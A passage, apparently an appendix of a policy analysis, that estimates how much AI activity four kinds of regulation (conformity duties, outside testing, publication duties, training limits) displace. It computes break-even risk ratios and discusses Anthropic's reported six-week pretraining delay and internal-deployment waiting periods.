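| Outside testing | 0 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 6 | 4 / 8 / 30 | 1 / 4 / 15 | 10% / 33% / 50% |
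| Training limits | 1 / 5 / 15 | 20 / 47 / 65 | 3 / 10 / 20 | 1 / 8 / 15 | 0% / 10% / 25% |

**Conformity duties, step by step.** The central estimates come from the following calculation.

1. Assume that small suppliers with one product provide 20 of the 100 units and larger suppliers provide 80. A small supplier using the simplified quality-management system pays 10% of its revenue. A larger one with two systems that each earn €20 million pays €400,000 on €40 million, or 1%.
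2. Automation cuts both costs by 40%, to 6% and 0.6%. The earlier example of a supplier that automates most of its paperwork gave a cut of 54%, but some suppliers will automate less.
3. A small supplier quits if its profit margin before the cost is below 6%. If three in ten are in that position, customers lose 20 × 0.3 = 6 units.
4. Half of those customers go to larger regulated suppliers, as websites did when they dropped small vendors after the GDPR. Of the other 3 units, 2 end and 1 moves to an exempt system.
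5. Larger suppliers drop features or products worth 2.5% of their use, which is 80 × 0.025 = 2 units. They also raise prices by 0.6%. If each 1% rise loses 2% of use, that is 80 × 0.012, or about 1 unit, and all of it goes to exempt systems.
6. Suppliers reclassify 15 units. French firms' under-reporting of their workforce rose by about 20 percentage points at the 50-employee threshold, but the AI Act's fines are heavier.
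7. One unit relocates, mostly businesses that use AI to manage staff and can open their next site abroad.

Withdrawal is therefore 2 + 2 = 4 units, and switching is 1 + 1 = 2. The high figure for reclassification, 40, assumes enforcement as weak as New York City's.

**Outside testing, step by step.**

1. Assume that approval takes six weeks at first, and that better tests and more testers cut the wait by a third, to four weeks.
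2. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a developer that stopped releasing models would lose its market position at a rate of 2.07 log points a year. At a constant rate, it would keep e^(−2.07), or 13%, of its share after a year. If it stayed four weeks behind, it would lose 1 − e^(−2.07 × 4/52), or about 15%.
3. The covered developers all wait, so they gain little from each other. Assume that exempt rivals capture a quarter of the 15%, or about 4 units.
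4. A four-week wait costs 4/52, or 7.7%, of a year's sales of a new model. If developers withhold models in the same proportion and use them only in-house, that is about 8 units.
5. Developers abandon 2 units and relocate 1. Both figures are guesses, but most of the AI products that companies held back from Europe did arrive there within a year.

The low estimates assume a two-week wait. The high ones assume 90 days, in which a developer would lose about a quarter of a year's sales and 40% of its market position if everyone else kept releasing. If exempt rivals took three-eighths of that lost market position, 15 units would switch. The high figure for internal use, 30, is also close to the estimate by Ewens and colleagues that regulatory costs reduced the yearly chance of a stock-market listing by about a third.

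The figures for publication duties are small because the large developers already publish most of what the law requires, and none appears to have moved because of California's law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports OpenAI's argument that even modest requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. That is hard to believe of publication duties, which cost at most 5% of revenue, though it might be true of a long wait for approval. The high figure for reclassification, 10, is based on Sarbanes-Oxley, where Dharmapala found about 13% more companies than expected just below the audit threshold.

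A training limit removes 70 units in every case, but the number that come back varies. The central estimate is 23, based on foreign branches replacing about a third of the lending that regulated British banks cut. Of those 23 units, 5 come back through moves abroad, 10 through relabelled research and 8 through rival developers. In the high case, 50 units (71%) come back, slightly more than the share in Fowlie's simulations of electricity when California's cap exempted out-of-state plants. In the low case, 5 come back. Costs barely fall because only the auditing gets cheaper, and software can't replace the research a developer has agreed not to do.

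How easily developers can relabel research depends on what the limit measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so score as less capable than it is.

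### The break-even value of k

The earlier formula, A(1 − kL), gives the fall in risk from the A units that leave a rule, where L is the leakage rate and k the relative risk of leaked activity. If each unit that stays becomes safer by a fraction g, the net fall in risk is

A(1 − kL) + g(100 − A),

and the mandate stops reducing risk when k reaches

k = [A + g(100 − A)] / (A × L).

For conformity duties, A is 1 + 4 + 15 + 2 = 22. All but the 4 withdrawn units reappear, so A × L is 18 and L is 0.82. If compliance makes the remaining 78 units 10% less risky, the break-even value is (22 + 7.8) / 18, or 1.7. For outside testing, A is 15 and A × L is 13. If testing makes the remaining 85 units 20% less risky, the break-even value is (15 + 17) / 13, or 2.5.

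| Mandate | L | Assumed g | Break-even k, central | Break-even k, from high to low responses | Break-even k if g is zero | Assumed actual k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reporting | 0.75 | 3% | 2.3 | 1.4 to 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Conformity duties | 0.82 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Outside testing | 0.87 | 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 to 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Training limits | 0.33 | 20% | 3.3 | 1.5 to 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

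The high leakage rates in the first three rows are fractions of a small amount. Under a publication rule, only 4 of the 100 units leave, and the benefit comes mainly from the 96 that stay. If those duties did not change developers' behavior, they would increase risk once k passed 1.3.

The last column combines three assumptions. A system that moves or escapes the legal definition is as risky as before (k = 1), a model that testing rules push in-house is 1.5 times as risky, and a system that customers switch to is three times as risky. For outside testing, the average is (1 × 1 + 8 × 1.5 + 4 × 3) / 13 = 25/13, or about 1.9. The net fall in risk is then 32 − 25 = 7 units, compared with about 8 for conformity duties and 2 for publication duties. The 37 units for training limits aren't comparable, because that row counts research and the others count use.

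All four mandates reduce risk in the central case. If every response were at its high value, however, outside testing would increase risk by about 30 units, because so much activity would move in-house or to exempt rivals. Training limits would increase risk by about 4 units, and the other two mandates would leave it roughly unchanged.

### What makes k large or small

AI activity that a mandate displaces is more dangerous when it moves to developers with weaker security or less monitoring, or to open-weight models that nobody monitors. If a developer protects its trained parameters poorly, thieves can also more easily steal a capable model and run it without any safeguards.

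AI use that a mandate pushes to a rival system is less dangerous when that system is less capable, but how much less depends on whether it can still do the particular harm. A model a year behind the frontier might be useless for a new kind of cyberattack but good enough to screen job applicants unfairly.

For training limits, k may change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind as AI comes to automate research. In the model, safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability, and the follower learns at half the leader's rate. The follower poses no catastrophic risk until its models can automate machine-learning engineering, so k for research that leaks to it starts at zero.

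After that, k can grow quickly. In Gan's calibration, each month of the leader's safety research multiplies later danger by e^(−0.086), and each month of the follower's by e^(−0.043). If both start with equal knowledge, after a year the follower is e^(0.043 × 12), or 1.7, times as dangerous as the leader at the same capability, and after two years it is 2.8 times as dangerous. The ratio k passes the central break-even value of 3.3 after about 28 months. Gan assumes the follower's slower learning rather than measuring it, so the dates are only illustrative.

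### One firm slows down: Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety projects. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

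The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Most of the loss would occur even if no competitor responded. Anthropic's other research and development continues, including work on existing models, and the postponed training run can use the results. In the terms used above, this is closer to reclassification than relocation. A law that limited only the start of pretraining would probably leave the same gap, and the high estimate of 20 reclassified units would be far too low for such a law.

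Limits that reach more of a developer's research have larger modelled effects.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |
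| Capability research capped at 15% of computing from January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development |

Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress and, for the longer wait, to every small improvement in a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already available, which is only slightly behind. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

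Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If Anthropic's next release slipped by the full six weeks and no other developer's did, the depreciation estimate above implies that its market share would end up about 21% lower than otherwise. Much of that business would probably go to other American developers covered by the same state laws, so little of it would move to less scrutinized systems or jurisdictions.

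One firm's restraint can achieve little even if its rivals don't speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. When one slows slightly, the others' best response in the baseline case is to change nothing, so the leakage rate is zero, but those two are still racing. When the first laboratory slows a great deal, its rivals also slow, but by less. A common rule for all three lengthens the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the contrast between slowing one firm and slowing all three is more informative than the percentages.

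In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that a pause by one firm need not fail. He defends a conditional version in which a company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. The company risks only a limited delay and may persuade others to join. Amodei similarly argues that when job candidates admire one company's safety practices, they push other companies to copy them. The estimate of 2 to 3 days includes neither effect.

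ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, which suggests investors didn't see it as a serious loss. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and one day's trading can't isolate the effect of one decision.

### The assumptions that matter most

Reclassification affects the break-even k more than any other response. If suppliers reclassify 5 units of high-risk systems instead of 15, the break-even k for conformity duties rises from 1.7 to 2.6. If they reclassify 40, it falls to 1.2. Raising relocation from 0 to 3 units lowers it only from 1.7 to 1.6. For a market-based rule, then, the wording of the high-risk definition and the chance of an inspection matter far more than whether firms threaten to leave.

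For outside testing, the equivalent question is whether the rule covers internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. If such a rule cut the shift to internal use from 8 units to 2, the break-even k would rise from 2.5 to 3.9.

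The writer Dwarkesh Patel would go further. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he thinks the waiting period for research use should begin only when the public gets the model, because a developer that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build its successor. This rule would remove the advantage of keeping a model in-house, but it might also push developers to release models before they are ready.

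The other assumption that matters is g, the amount by which a rule makes the remaining activity safer. Nobody has measured g for any of the four mandates. The break-even k for conformity duties falls to 1.4 if g is 5% instead of 10%, and rises to 2.1 if g is 20%.

Developers could also offset part of a safety gain by going faster. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, when safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories race harder, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain. If outside testing lost 30% of its benefit in the same way, g would fall from 20% to 14% and the break-even k from 2.5 to 2.1. Gan also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

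For training limits, g hardly matters, because so few of the 100 units remain. The result depends almost entirely on how much research reappears, and therefore on which countries and developers the limit covers.

Market size adds less uncertainty because the ranges assume a rule made by the EU or the United States. A smaller country would lose more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that Britain's limited market could leave it open to regulatory flight. It also argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it, so a country that drives out developers but keeps access to their products would lose less than it might seem.

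The formula counts every withdrawn product as a reduction in risk and ignores the benefits people lose, so a higher withdrawal figure makes a mandate look better. A rule that led to the withdrawal of a harmless medical tool would score well.

### Does evidence from factories and banks apply to AI?

The strongest objection is that harm from AI may not scale with activity the way pollution does. If a third of the smelting moves to Mexico, roughly a third of the lead goes with it. But a single developer might cause an AI catastrophe, which would affect people everywhere, so a leakage rate of 0.1 could be enough to cancel a rule's benefits.

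Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 10%. A rule halves the risk at nine of them, bringing their combined risk to 4.5%. The tenth is exempt, so it attracts talent and customers from the others and rushes to build frontier systems. If its own risk rises to 8% as a result, the total becomes about 12.5%, which is higher than before the rule.

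The objection is weak for most conformity duties. The harm from biased hiring software and faulty medical systems grows with the number of people who use them, much as pollution adds up. The objection also matters little for publication duties, because so few developers have a reason to leave.

For outside testing and training limits, the formula can include the danger only through k. In the example, the tenth developer's risk rises eightfold, and an average that treats it like any other exempt firm would not reflect this. But the example requires the exempt developer to reach the frontier. Chinese developers are usually six to twelve months behind, have less access to advanced chips, and learn from the leaders' work. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch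 up, despite starting only six months behind.

That gives a government some time, but it doesn't remove the problem. Gan finds that two kinds of domestic rule, a monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement to do research with older models, lower the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raise the world's when the follower keeps racing. Both slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Amodei's proposed waiting period is the second kind of rule. The break-even value of 3.3 for training limits is therefore probably too optimistic for a limit that applies to only one country.

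A verified agreement between the two countries would address this, but it becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows, because a country that cheats can then advance faster. In Gan's example, both countries gain enough to keep paying for the necessary monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost month 32.

A related objection is that studies of slower industries may understate how early AI activity moves. Shadow banks took eight years to nearly double their share of American home loans, whereas programmers replaced Fable 5 within days. The five-year horizon partly addresses this because it covers how much activity has moved by the end, regardless of when it started. It helps less if the most dangerous models arrive early in the five years, as the AI Futures Project expects, because a rival would then need only a brief lead to do the harm.
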